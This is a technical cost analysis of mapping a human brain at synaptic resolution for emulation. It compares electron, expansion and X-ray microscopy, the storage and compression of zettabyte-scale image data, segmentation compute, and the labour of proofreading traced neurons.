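If a microscope lasts five years and its upkeep over that time costs as much as the purchase, each microscope-year costs 40 percent of the purchase price. Zanichelli and colleagues give roughly this ratio of upkeep to purchase price, with purchase prices from $0.5 million to $10 million. The Princeton machine costs about $500,000, so 490,000 microscope-years would cost $98 billion. A 61-beam microscope costs about $4 million, so even the optimistic 190,000 microscope-years would cost about $300 billion.

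This is where the common estimate of "order $100 billion" for scanning a human brain with electron microscopes comes from, and it is nearer the bottom of the range than the middle. Multiplying Wellcome's $200–300 million for imaging one mouse by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion. At the commercial rates of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues quote for running an advanced instrument, the scan would cost trillions. A buyer of tens of thousands of microscopes would surely pay less for each, but only a very large discount would bring the total much below $100 billion.

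### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so the tissue has to swell before synapses are visible. Technicians bind the tissue's proteins to a gel, break up the structures that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel then swells and moves the proteins apart while keeping their relative positions.

The best demonstration so far is LICONN, which Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They swelled mouse cortex about 16-fold with three interlocking gels, stained nearly all the protein in it and imaged it with a standard confocal microscope. Relative to the tissue's original size, the resolution was about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Two people then traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in all, without seeing a separate fluorescent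 label that marked the same axons. They went wrong on one of the 37. They also found 90 percent of the spines, the small knobs on dendrites where many synapses sit. This is good evidence that expanded tissue holds enough detail for mapping, at least over short distances.

LICONN imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. A microscope running at that rate all year would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. If a confocal microscope costs perhaps $300,000, the total with the same allowance for upkeep is about $110 billion, which is no cheaper than electron microscopy.

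Faster microscopes could bring large savings. A light-sheet microscope illuminates one thin plane of the sample at a time and photographs it all at once. The fastest one for large samples, ExA-SPIM, records up to 946 million voxels a second, against 17 million for LICONN. That 56-fold increase in speed would cut the imaging time from 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. An ExA-SPIM costs $175,000 to $250,000, so finishing in one year would require 16,000 microscopes costing up to $4 billion. Finishing in five years would require only 3,200 microscopes and about $1.6 billion, including upkeep.

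But this calculation combines the speed of one instrument with the resolution of another. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* gives ExA-SPIM's optical resolution as 1.5 micrometres across and 3 in depth. Swelling the tissue 16-fold would improve that to about 94 and 188 nanometres, but the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. To match LICONN's 20 nanometres across, the tissue would have to swell 75-fold, and the most researchers have achieved is around 40-fold. The microscope is fast because it has a very wide field of view, and lenses with a wide field usually gather light from too narrow a cone to show fine detail. The Allen Institute group is working on a custom lens that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres with moderate swelling, which is close to the resolution needed but still not enough to trace every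 neuron.

Each voxel of expanded tissue also gives off little light, because swelling the tissue 16-fold in each direction spreads its dye through about 4,000 times the volume. The camera may therefore need longer exposures. Collins and colleagues expect denser stains to make up for some of the lost light.

A microscope that came out in March 2026 gives a better idea of what is feasible now. *pan-ASLM* (Mekbib, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a light-sheet microscope built for highly expanded tissue. It records 183 million voxels a second, about 15 times the rate of the confocal microscope used for comparison, and has a lateral resolution of 25 to 30 nanometres after correcting for the expansion. Imaging a human brain would take about 85,000 microscope-years at LICONN's voxel size, or about 210,000 with 10-nanometre cubic voxels, which would make better use of the microscope's depth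 resolution. At an assumed $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $9–21 billion. These estimates are also optimistic, because they assume the microscopes always run at top speed and because Mekbib and colleagues showed images of brain tissue but did not trace neurons through them.

Collins and colleagues also estimated the imaging time for three other pairings of a published microscope with a published expansion method. Two of them, at 24-fold expansion, would take 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years. The third, which uses the gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light and only 4.5-fold expansion, would take 11,363. This last estimate doesn't support the figure of 16,000, because it equates small voxels with sharp images. Collins and colleagues concede that their voxel sizes are a best case. Here the voxels would be about 12 nanometres wide, but the blur of ordinary light, 250 nanometres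 divided by 4.5, would still be about 56 nanometres, nearly five times as wide.

The evidence suggests that imaging one structural stain would take roughly 85,000 to 500,000 microscope-years with existing optics. The 16,000 figure is a design target. It isn't absurd, since few people have yet worked on microscopes for highly expanded tissue, and a well-funded optics program would probably get below 85,000 within a few years, though it's hard to say how far below.

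Mapping specific molecules would add to the imaging time. LICONN's 6.5 hours covered only the general protein stain. To show where a particular receptor sits, technicians add an antibody with its own dye, and a microscope can tell apart only four to six dyes at once. Mapping 20 proteins would take about four or five rounds of staining, washing and imaging. Five rounds at full resolution would raise the imaging time from 16,000 microscope-years to 80,000, or from 85,000 to 425,000. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to predict where certain synaptic proteins lie from the general stain alone, and its predictions were accurate on tissue not used in training. This could reduce the number of rounds, but only for molecules whose position leaves some trace in the structure.

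The $1.6 billion and $4 billion estimates are far below the $72 billion that follows from Payne's forecast for the mouse. This is partly because they cover only microscopes, whereas the $72 billion scales up the budget of a whole imaging project. But Payne cites the ExA-SPIM paper for the tenfold saving over electron microscopy, so the $72 billion also depends on a microscope that cannot yet image what it would need to. A budget of $10–100 billion for expansion imaging, depending on the optics and the number of stains, fits the evidence better than $4 billion.

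### X-rays

X-rays pass through millimetres of tissue, so using them could avoid most of the cutting. The sample turns in the beam while a detector records it from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the interior. Fine detail requires an extremely bright beam, which in practice comes from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator hundreds of metres around. Each synchrotron feeds experimental stations called beamlines, and researchers already compete for time on them.

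The method is fast at coarse resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons in the Asia-Pacific region, has reached one cubic millimetre a minute and aims to map a whole human brain at 0.3 micrometres. A single beamline at that speed would finish in 2.3 years. The map would show cells and long-distance fibres but no synapses, and SYNAPSE has no plans to image at finer resolution.

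Sharper images exist only for small samples. One group achieved a resolution better than 100 nanometres across 0.06 cubic millimetres. Another achieved better than 40 nanometres and identified individual synapses, by freezing the tissue and embedding it in radiation-resistant resin. These precautions were necessary because finer detail requires a larger dose of X-rays, which damages the tissue during imaging. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this damage is the main limit on X-ray resolution, and about 10 nanometres is possible in theory.

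Swelling the tissue first would avoid much of the difficulty, because a beamline working at 0.3 micrometres would then resolve about 19 nanometres of the original brain. But a human brain swollen 16-fold in each dimension would fill nearly 5 cubic metres, and imaging it at SYNAPSE's current speed would take about 9,300 beamline-years. The collaboration hopes to reach 0.2 cubic millimetres a second in its next phase, which would cut this to about 780 beamline-years, or 16 years on 50 beamlines.

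The chief obstacle is contrast, because a swollen gel is mostly water and barely shows up in X-rays. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reports what its author believes are the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. The images, made with a gold stain and an ordinary laboratory X-ray source, showed cell bodies but not the fibres between them, because the gold also stuck where it should not. The stain would need further changes to withstand a synchrotron. A crash program should fund this work, since success would make imaging much faster, but it should not rely on that success. Collins and colleagues go further and recommend exploring X-rays before anyone invests very large sums in mapping a human brain by other means.

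### How fast a crash program could go

If microscopes were the only constraint, a program could shorten imaging to any length of time by buying enough of them. The table gives the number needed to image one human brain in five years with a single structural stain.

| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes | Purchase and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope, optimistic | 190,000 | 38,000 | $300 billion |
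| Princeton electron microscope | 490,000 | 98,000 | $98 billion |
| LICONN as published | 900,000 | 180,000 | $110 billion |
| pan-ASLM light sheet | 85,000–210,000 | 17,000–42,000 | $9–21 billion |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM speed | 16,000 | 3,200 | $1.6 billion |

Nobody could buy these machines today. Only a handful of institutions own several fast electron microscopes, and The Transmitter reports that access is scarce enough that Davi Bock's new project will take requests from researchers who have none. Manufacturers sell a few hundred research-grade confocal and light-sheet microscopes a year. Light-sheet microscopes are fairly simple, consisting mainly of lasers, lenses, a camera and a moving stage, so a new factory could make them in large numbers. Production of electron microscopes would be harder to expand because they need high vacuum and precise magnetic lenses.

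Suppose a factory delivered 300 light-sheet microscopes in its first year and doubled its output every year after that, with each machine starting work the year after delivery. The program would accumulate 16,000 microscope-years by the end of year six and 85,000 early in year nine. If the microscopes proved five times slower than expected, imaging would therefore take only a little over two years longer, though spending on microscopes would rise from about $2 billion to almost $10 billion. A wartime effort might increase output faster, but this schedule suggests that imaging would take most of a decade from the day the design was settled, even with ample money.

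To image 1.2 million blocks in five years, the laboratory would have to start preparing about 660 a day. Each block needs five days of chemistry, so about 3,300 would be in process at any time. If each block needed an hour and a half of handling for one stain, the whole brain would take about 900 person-years of work. At two and a half hours per block, enough for three or four rounds of staining, it would take 1,500.

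Thinner pieces would require considerably more labour. The pan-ASLM microscope can focus only 2 millimetres into the gel, which corresponds to about 125 micrometres of original tissue, so each block would have to be cut into eight slices. At the same handling time per piece, the labour would rise to between 7,000 and 12,000 person-years, which would still cost only one or two billion dollars at $150,000 per person-year. Recruiting people would be harder than paying them, because so few laboratories practise high expansion that the program would have to train nearly everyone itself. Robots could do much of the routine handling, which is mostly moving gels between baths.

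Electron microscopy would need a larger operating staff. If one technician could look after ten microscopes, the 38,000 machines in the table would need 3,800 technicians on shift at any time, or about 16,000 in total to cover nights and weekends. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the necessary facilities to semiconductor plants. That seems about right for the buildings and the discipline of the work, but a program scanning one person's brain couldn't discard a bad block the way a semiconductor plant discards a bad wafer.

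If the model turned out to need a molecule that nobody had stained for, how much the team could recover would depend on the imaging method. Some electron microscopes destroy or discard each layer after imaging it, and so does the approach that dissolves the gel. Sections collected on tape survive, so technicians can image them again at higher magnification and, with some methods, stain them afterwards. X-rays cause radiation damage but generally leave the sample usable for other methods. A cautious team would prefer a process that keeps the tissue, even if it were slower, and would hold other well-preserved brains in reserve.

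Rehearsing on whole mice would cost little. Each would take about 35 microscope-years with the pan-ASLM instrument, so a dozen would add only half a percent to the imaging bill. But the rehearsals would delay the human scan, which should wait until researchers have built a model from the mouse data. The rehearsals should also include human cortex removed during surgery, because some problems won't show up in mice. For example, an antibody that works in mouse tissue may fail in human tissue. Surgeons can hand over the cortex for fixing within minutes.

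## Storing the images and the computing hardware

One uncompressed scan of a human brain would fill more disk space than the world's factories now produce in a year. How much of the scan to keep is largely a choice, and keeping less can cut the cost of disks from nearly $100 billion to less than $1 billion.

### How much data a human brain would produce

At 10 nanometres to a voxel, a millimetre is 100,000 voxels long, so a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, voxels. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. If the camera records brightness in two bytes per voxel, the images of one stain take up 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes). A large disk drive in 2026 holds 30 terabytes, so one copy would fill 80 million drives. If each drew 8 watts, they would need about 640 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

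Other estimates are close to this. Zanichelli and colleagues assume a brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres and the same two bytes per voxel, which gives 2.0 to 2.8 zettabytes. Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, gives "as much as a zettabyte", which is roughly what 10-nanometre voxels need at one byte each, a common format for electron microscope images. Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes* scales the images of the human cortex fragment up to 1.6 zettabytes. Januszewski also expected 25 petabytes from 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, which would scale to 2 to 3 zettabytes for a whole human brain.

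The total depends heavily on voxel size, because halving the resolution in every direction cuts the data eightfold. Voxels of 25 nanometres would cut it 15.6-fold, to about 154 exabytes, but the thinnest axons would then be only two voxels across and hard for software to trace. LICONN, the expansion method that people have actually traced axons with, used voxels of 9.7 by 9.7 by 25.9 nanometres. At that size, a human brain comes to about one zettabyte, so the saving with some evidence behind it is about 2.4-fold.

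Each extra stain adds to the storage needed. Twenty proteins plus the structural stain, all at full resolution, would take 50 zettabytes, and the 30-colour scan that Zanichelli and colleagues consider would take 72. A program probably wouldn't need full resolution for the proteins, since voxels of 50 nanometres may well be enough to estimate how much of a receptor sits at a given synapse. Each channel at that resolution takes 125 times less space, so twenty would add about 0.4 zettabytes.

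### Disks and tape

The hard disk industry shipped at least 325 exabytes in the third quarter of 2024 (StorageNewsletter, *Nearline HDDs Continues to Surge in 3CQ24*). Western Digital shipped 164 exabytes of that, or about half (StorageNewsletter, *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24*). In April to June 2026 it shipped 231 exabytes (Reportify, *Electronic Components Sector*, 2026). If it still has half the market, the industry ships about 1.8 zettabytes a year at that rate. If its share of capacity is closer to 42 percent, its share of revenue in 2025, the figure is 2.2 zettabytes. One raw copy of a human brain would therefore take 13 to 16 months of world hard disk production.

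AI data centres have already claimed most of that production. Huxiu's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), an analysis of the disk industry, estimates a shortfall of about 300 exabytes in 2026 and forecasts no large increase in supply before 2028. Seagate and Western Digital have told investors that their data-centre disks are sold out through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Switching to flash memory would not solve the problem, since Yezhkova and Seminara (2026) do not expect meaningful relief in that market before 2028 either.

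Disk and flash drives have both doubled in price as a result, according to Shanklin (2026), *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. Tom's Hardware gives a price of $1,216 (about $40 a terabyte) for a 30-terabyte disk in August 2026, up from $495 a year earlier. Those figures come from a company that sells storage systems, so they may not be typical. Big customers pay far less. Western Digital took in $3.02 billion on 215 exabytes in one quarter, or $14 a terabyte, according to Heaton, *AI just claimed your spinning disks too*. The quarter before, it took in $2.8 billion on 204 exabytes, which is nearly the same price, according to StatementDog's summary, *威騰電子 (WDC) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Prices have gone up since, so $15 a terabyte is a fair contract price for late 2026.

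At those prices, the disks alone for one raw copy would cost $36 billion on contract or $96 billion on the open market. Flash, at about $750 a terabyte, would cost $1.8 trillion.

Data that is rarely read is usually stored on magnetic tape. Cartridges sold for roughly $5 a terabyte before the shortage, and at that price a raw copy of the images would cost about $12 billion. But tape makers ship about 70 exabytes a year before compression, so at that rate they would need more than 30 years to supply 2.4 zettabytes. A crash program could pay for more tape factories, and it would have several years' notice. Tape could still serve only as an archive, because it is slow to search and tracing software has to jump around in the images.

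The shortage may also have eased or worsened by the time the program needs the space. Huxiu puts growth in the supply of data-centre disks at 30 to 35 percent a year. If total production grew by 30 percent a year from 2 zettabytes, it would pass 12 zettabytes in 2033, and a raw copy would then take about a fifth of one year's output. But demand is growing faster, at 40 to 50 percent a year, so prices may not fall.

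### How fast the data would arrive

A one-year scan would produce about 76 terabytes of data a second, and a ten-year scan about 7.6. A microscope that records 200 million voxels a second produces 0.4 gigabytes a second, which an ordinary 10-gigabit network cable can carry. The data becomes hard to handle only where thousands of these streams are combined.

Zanichelli and colleagues list existing systems that handle data at similar rates. The detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produce about a petabyte of raw data a second, which filters cut to 50 terabytes. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, processes more than 500 petabytes a day, or about 6 terabytes a second. A ten-year scan would produce data only slightly faster than that, and a one-year scan 13 times as fast. Google has demonstrated 13 petabits a second inside its data centres, about 20 times what a one-year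 scan in a single stain needs, but a one-year scan in 30 colours would need 18 petabits a second without compression. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that bandwidth shouldn't be a fundamental obstacle, as long as the program compresses the images and puts the computers next to the microscopes.

A slow scan might still need a large network, though. Suppose imaging takes 85,000 microscope-years and a factory doubles its output of microscopes every year, as in the earlier schedule for light-sheet machines. The microscopes would image about 45 percent of the brain in the factory's eighth year and finish early in its ninth, when they would be producing nearly 70 terabytes a second. The scan would therefore need nearly the same network as a one-year scan, but only at the end.

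### Compressing the images

The safest large reduction in image storage on record is 17-fold. Shapson-Coe, Schalek and colleagues achieved it in *Denoising-based Image Compression for Connectomics* (2021) by using machine learning to remove random speckle from electron microscope images, then saving them in a standard image format. The speckle takes up a great deal of space and carries no anatomical information. Software traced neurons in the compressed images with negligible loss of accuracy. The same compression would shrink the images of a human brain from 2.4 zettabytes to 141 exabytes, which would take $2.1 billion of disks at the contract price.

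Li, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EM-Compressor*, reached 128-fold on images from the human cortex fragment. They trained a neural network called a variational autoencoder, whose first half squeezes an image into a small grid of numbers and whose second half rebuilds the image from that grid. If the first half halves the width and height n times and keeps C numbers at each point of the grid, and if each number takes j bits where each original pixel took i, the compression ratio is

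r = (4ⁿ ÷ C) × (i ÷ j)

One of their models, with n = 3 and C = 1, replaces each patch of 64 eight-bit pixels with a single number. Storing that number in four bits gives a compression ratio of 64 × 2 = 128. Four bits allow only 16 different values, but the network can still rebuild a recognisable patch because it also uses the neighbouring patches and has learned what brain tissue generally looks like.

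This experiment supports a weaker claim than Zanichelli and colleagues make when they cite its result as a 128-fold reduction that does not compromise later reconstruction. Li and colleagues tested their networks on two small blocks of tissue, 512 pixels on a side, and measured how well software could outline the cells in each image, but they did not follow axons over long distances. A loss of accuracy too small to notice in one section could matter a great deal over the thousands of sections that an axon crosses.

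*Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from much the same group, went further by replacing each patch with the nearest entry in a codebook of 256 patterns. The accuracy of cell outlines in mouse cerebellum hardly changed between 16-fold and 256-fold compression. At 512-fold, software found synapses in human cortex with 93.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.1 percent on the original images. But the human cortex images became much less similar to the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity fell from 0.98 at 16-fold to 0.73 at 256-fold and 0.46 at 1,024-fold.

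Yang and colleagues also noticed that the rebuilt images sometimes contained complete membranes where the originals had faint or broken ones. They consider this a benefit because it stopped the software from merging neighbouring cells. It's a concern for emulating a particular person, though, because the network fills gaps with what tissue usually looks like, and the compressed image won't show where that is wrong. A generic emulation could tolerate a fair number of such errors.

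One remedy, proposed by Yang and colleagues, is to compress nearly all the images heavily and compress the important parts less, using detectors to pick out the regions worth saving. If a program saved a cube half a micrometre wide around each of 170 trillion synapses, those cubes would make up about 1.8 percent of the brain. Their images would take 43 exabytes raw, or under 3 with 16-fold compression. The rest of the brain, compressed 1,024-fold, would take a little over 2, so the whole archive would come to about 5 exabytes.

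All these tests used electron microscope images. Expansion microscopy produces a different kind of noise, because each voxel gives off few photons, so a program that relied on it would have to repeat the tests. It would also have to decide what information it can discard before it knows which details a working model needs. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues think the first whole-brain projects will probably have to keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells.

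### Tracing the images and discarding them

The other way to save space is to trace the neurons as the images come in and then delete the images. A record of the wiring takes up only a few petabytes. Li and colleagues say that imaging and segmentation would ideally be seamlessly linked, but that at present they usually happen in different buildings, months or years apart.

The program would still need a buffer for images waiting to be processed. If the software ran a month behind the microscopes, a ten-year scan would need 20 exabytes of raw storage and a one-year scan would need 200. Software also has to match each block of tissue with its neighbours, which technicians might image years later. To allow for this, the program could keep the images of a layer 10 micrometres deep on every face of each 1-millimetre block. These are about 6 percent of all the images and would take up 8.5 exabytes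 after 17-fold compression.

| Approach | One copy (exabytes) | Disks at $15 a terabyte | Disks at $40 a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 10-nanometre voxels | 2,400 | $36 billion | $96 billion |
| Raw, 25-nanometre voxels | 154 | $2.3 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 17-fold compression | 141 | $2.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 128-fold compression | 19 | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 1,024-fold, with synapses at 16-fold | 5 | $0.08 billion | $0.2 billion |
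| Trace and discard, one-year scan | 200 | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Trace and discard, ten-year scan | 20 | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

The last two rows cover only the one-month buffer. For a ten-year scan, that buffer costs as much as keeping images of the entire brain at 128-fold compression, so deleting the images would save almost no money. It would also prevent anyone from checking a doubtful join between two fibres against the images, or running better software over the old data. FlyWire could map the fly brain only because Bock's lab still had images it had taken years earlier. If the program had kept the tissue, technicians could in principle image a doubtful spot again, but they couldn't do that for millions of spots.

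It would be more sensible to keep the main copy at 17-fold compression until proofreading is finished, with a backup at 128-fold. Together the two copies would take up 160 exabytes, which would require $2.4–6.4 billion of disks. Servers, buildings and electricity are extra, and any part of the archive that has to be fast will be expensive. A 25-petabyte system that mixes flash with disk costs $12.9 million, according to Tom's Hardware, which is more than $500 a terabyte.

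### Aligning and segmenting the images

Software must line up the images before it can trace anything in them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, misalignment is a dominant cause of tracing errors, and the best recent software misaligns as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs. At 25,000 sections per millimetre, that is still about 15 bad matches per millimetre of depth. djbinder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, finds no good public estimate of the cost of aligning images of a whole brain, but expects it to be lower than the cost of segmentation. That seems likely, because software can do much of the alignment on shrunken copies of the images.

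The cost of segmentation depends on how many arithmetic operations the software performs on each voxel. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can sustain perhaps 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this kind of work and rents for about $2 an hour.

| Operations per voxel | Chip-years for a human brain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13,000 | $0.2 billion |
| 1 million | 130,000 | $2 billion |
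| 10 million | 1.3 million | $22 billion |

Published estimates of the cost of segmentation differ widely. djbinder thinks it would be small compared with the cost of the microscopes, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. But Payne estimated that segmenting one mouse brain with the methods of the time would cost $800 million. Scaled up by volume, that becomes $1.9 trillion for a human brain, which implies nearly a billion operations per voxel. Some of the gap reflects real computing needs, because the flood-filling networks that Google has used trace one neuron at a time and may process the same voxels repeatedly. Payne expects better software to cut the cost ten- to hundredfold, which would still leave $19–190 billion.

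A budget of $2–20 billion is therefore a target, and it requires software roughly 100 to 1,000 times cheaper to run than the methods behind Payne's starting figure. Using a cheap method everywhere and an expensive one only in difficult places would help, but running those older methods on just 1 percent of the brain would still cost $19 billion. Engineers can start developing cheaper software now, using the cubic millimetres of cortex that have already been imaged. Planners should also expect to pay for segmentation more than once, because they will want to segment the whole brain again whenever the software improves.

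The supply of chips looks less worrying than the supply of disks. Segmenting the brain in one year would take about 130,000 H100s, at a million operations per voxel. The world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to djbinder's figures.

### Running the finished model

djbinder estimates that running one human emulation at the speed of a living brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. Memory limits the model more than arithmetic does. After savings from updating synapses only when a spike arrives, the calculations would occupy roughly 4,500 to 15,000 chips, but the state of the synapses fills 3 to 5 petabytes and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Taken literally, those numbers give 38,000 to 63,000 chips, so the central figure seems to assume that researchers can shrink the synapse data by at least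 half. For budgeting, 10,000 to 50,000 chips is a reasonable range, and at $2 an hour they would cost $175–880 million a year. Moving data between chips could slow the model down. A human-scale simulation described by Zanichelli and colleagues used 14,012 processors and much simpler neurons, and it still ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Fitting the model to recordings of living neurons would need further computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider that cost too variable to estimate.

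## Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

The stored images show membranes and synapses, but not which stretches of membrane belong to the same cell. Segmentation software groups them by cell, and proofreaders correct its mistakes. At the pace people managed on the largest human sample, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years, so software has to do nearly all of the proofreading.

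### How software traces a neuron

Segmentation programs are neural networks trained on examples that people have outlined by hand. The networks learn the visual patterns of cell membranes and of the structures inside cells, as Jain and Lichtman explain. In one common design, the network estimates how likely each pair of nearby voxels is to lie inside the same cell. A second program then uses these estimates to group the voxels into segments, each of which is ideally one whole neuron. A flood-filling network instead starts from a point inside one neuron and spreads outward, predicting at each step which neighbouring voxels belong to that neuron.

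Both designs make two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, often where an axon becomes very thin or a section is missing. A merger joins two neurons into one, often where damage or weak staining hides the membrane between them. Engineers can set the software to join voxels only at very high confidence, which produces few mergers but many splits, or use a lower threshold, which does the reverse. Splits are usually easier to repair because they leave a loose fragment that someone can reattach, while a merger gives one cell another cell's connections and may pull in further cells.

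According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, 29 expert proofreaders corrected the tracing errors in the male fly project over three years. They began by attaching stray cell bodies to their main fibres, then cut apart the largest mergers. They repeated these steps for each half of the brain and for the nerve cord as the images became available.

Reconstructed neurons from mouse cortex need far more corrections than those from flies. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for FlyWire at about three million edits, or 22 per neuron. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in MICrONS, the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 1,500 finished cells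 took more than a million edits, or nearly 700 per cell. The MICrONS team also had to reconstruct parts of the volume separately because sections were missing. Imaging defects are a primary cause of tracing errors, so spending money on cleaner sections and images would reduce proofreading later.

### Why small error rates ruin long axons

Suppose software has a chance p of making an error in each millimetre of axon, and that errors in different millimetres are independent. The chance of tracing L millimetres without an error is then

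(1 − p)^L

A human brain is about 140 millimetres wide, so an axon that links the two sides of the cortex might run for 150 millimetres.

| Chance of an error per millimetre | Chance of tracing all 150 millimetres |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 98.5% |

With images 20 nanometres apart, each millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 of them. An error rate of 0.1 percent per millimetre therefore allows only one mistake in 50 million images.

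The part of an axon between the cell body and the first error is still correct and usable. At an error rate of 1 percent per millimetre, about half of a 150-millimetre axon would on average stay attached to its cell body. But an axon that crosses the brain makes many of its synapses near the far end, where they are most likely to be lost. The formula also leaves out branches. An error on the main trunk cuts off everything beyond it, while an error near a tip cuts off only a short piece, so proofreaders can save time by checking the trunks first.

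There is little direct evidence on error rates in expanded tissue. The LICONN test had one mistake in 880 micrometres of axon, which suggests roughly one error per millimetre, though a single mistake cannot establish the rate even to within a factor of ten. That rate is about a thousand times too high to trace most axons across a human brain, and it would still be too high if it were ten times lower.

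### Hours of work per neuron

| Tissue | Time per neuron | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, early effort | 11.2 hours | tracing by hand |
| Fly, FlyWire | about 28 minutes | correcting software |
| Male fly | about 32 minutes | correcting software |
| Mouse cortex | about 40 hours | the nearby part of one large cell's axon |
| Human cortex fragment | over 3.5 hours | only the parts inside a slab 0.17 millimetres thick |

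The FlyWire and male fly times come from dividing total labour by the number of neurons, assuming 2,000 hours per person-year. They roughly agree with Schons, who estimates 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron. The other figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues.

The figure of 40 hours per mouse neuron is one expert's private estimate for pyramidal cells, whose axons are among the hardest to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues put the labor at about $400, at $10 an hour, and say customers of a tracing service might pay $500 to $1,000. The $70 billion estimate for a mouse assumes $1,000 per neuron, which is therefore close to what a customer might pay for a difficult cell and probably too high as an average. Costs have also started to fall. In a newer, cleaner set of images from mouse hippocampus, proofreading similar axons took about a fifth of the effort, which would cut the 40 hours to eight.

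By contrast, the human figure of 3.5 hours is too low for a complete neuron traced with the same tools, perhaps many times too low for a cell with a long axon. The human fragment is a thin slab, and most long axons leave it after a short distance, so reviewers could correct only the part of each neuron that lay inside. The original release had just 104 proofread cells.

### The labour for a human brain

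If each neuron takes 3.5 hours of human work, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. At $50,000 per person-year, that would cost $7.5 trillion. An 80-fold reduction in labor, about what Google reports for its tracing program PATHFINDER, would lower the total to 1.9 million person-years and $94 billion.

To keep the work within $10 billion, a program would have to cut the labour 750-fold, to 200,000 person-years. That is equivalent to 40,000 proofreaders working for five years and spending an average of 17 seconds on each neuron. If proofreaders were paid $10 an hour, a 300-fold cut would be enough, but finding and training so many people would be harder than paying them.

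These totals treat all neurons alike, although about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up a tenth of its volume. Most of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. Nobody has published a proofreading time for human granule cells. If proofreading one took half an hour, about as long as a fly neuron takes, the total would fall by more than two-thirds.

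| Time per neuron outside the cerebellum | Time per neuron in the cerebellum | Person-years | After an 80-fold cut | Cut needed for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 150 million | 1.9 million | 750-fold |
| 3.5 hours | 30 minutes | 47 million | 0.6 million | 235-fold |
| 3.5 hours | 5 minutes | 33 million | 0.4 million | 160-fold |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 85 million | 1.1 million | 430-fold |
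| 40 hours | 30 minutes | 357 million | 4.5 million | 1,800-fold |

Once each granule cell takes only minutes, the total depends mainly on the other 17 billion neurons, most of them in the cortex. Their average time per cell is probably between 3.5 hours, which leaves out most of the long axons, and 40 hours, which treats every cell like a large pyramidal cell.

A generic emulation might avoid tracing most of the cerebellum. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Japanese simulation of 68 billion cerebellar neurons that used statistical rules instead of a traced map to set its connections. The simulation reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. One reflex is weak evidence that the rest of the cerebellum would work, and an individual emulation built this way would lose whatever that person's cerebellum had learned.

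### Checking the shape of the whole neuron

Older segmentation software decides whether to join two fragments based mainly on the small region where they meet. PATHFINDER also examines the shape that the join would produce. It proposes many ways of assembling the fragments. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, then uses features such as branching, curvature and proportions to score how plausible each assembly is. A good scorer should reject a join that would give a neuron two cell bodies or make an axon double back sharply, even when the local image looks convincing.

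Google tested the system on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, and it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. Google projected from this that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than previously estimated. The tissue had been imaged unusually well, with an ion beam removing very thin layers between images. Zanichelli and colleagues say the result still needs to be validated on other data and other kinds of microscope. For a crash program, validation on expansion microscopy matters most, because the cheapest imaging plans depend on it.

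The projected speed also implies more work than the 80-fold cut does. Schons reports that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. That is exactly 84 times the earlier pace of 800 cubic micrometres an hour, so it is probably the pace of a person correcting PATHFINDER's output. At that pace, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years, three times the result of dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by 80.

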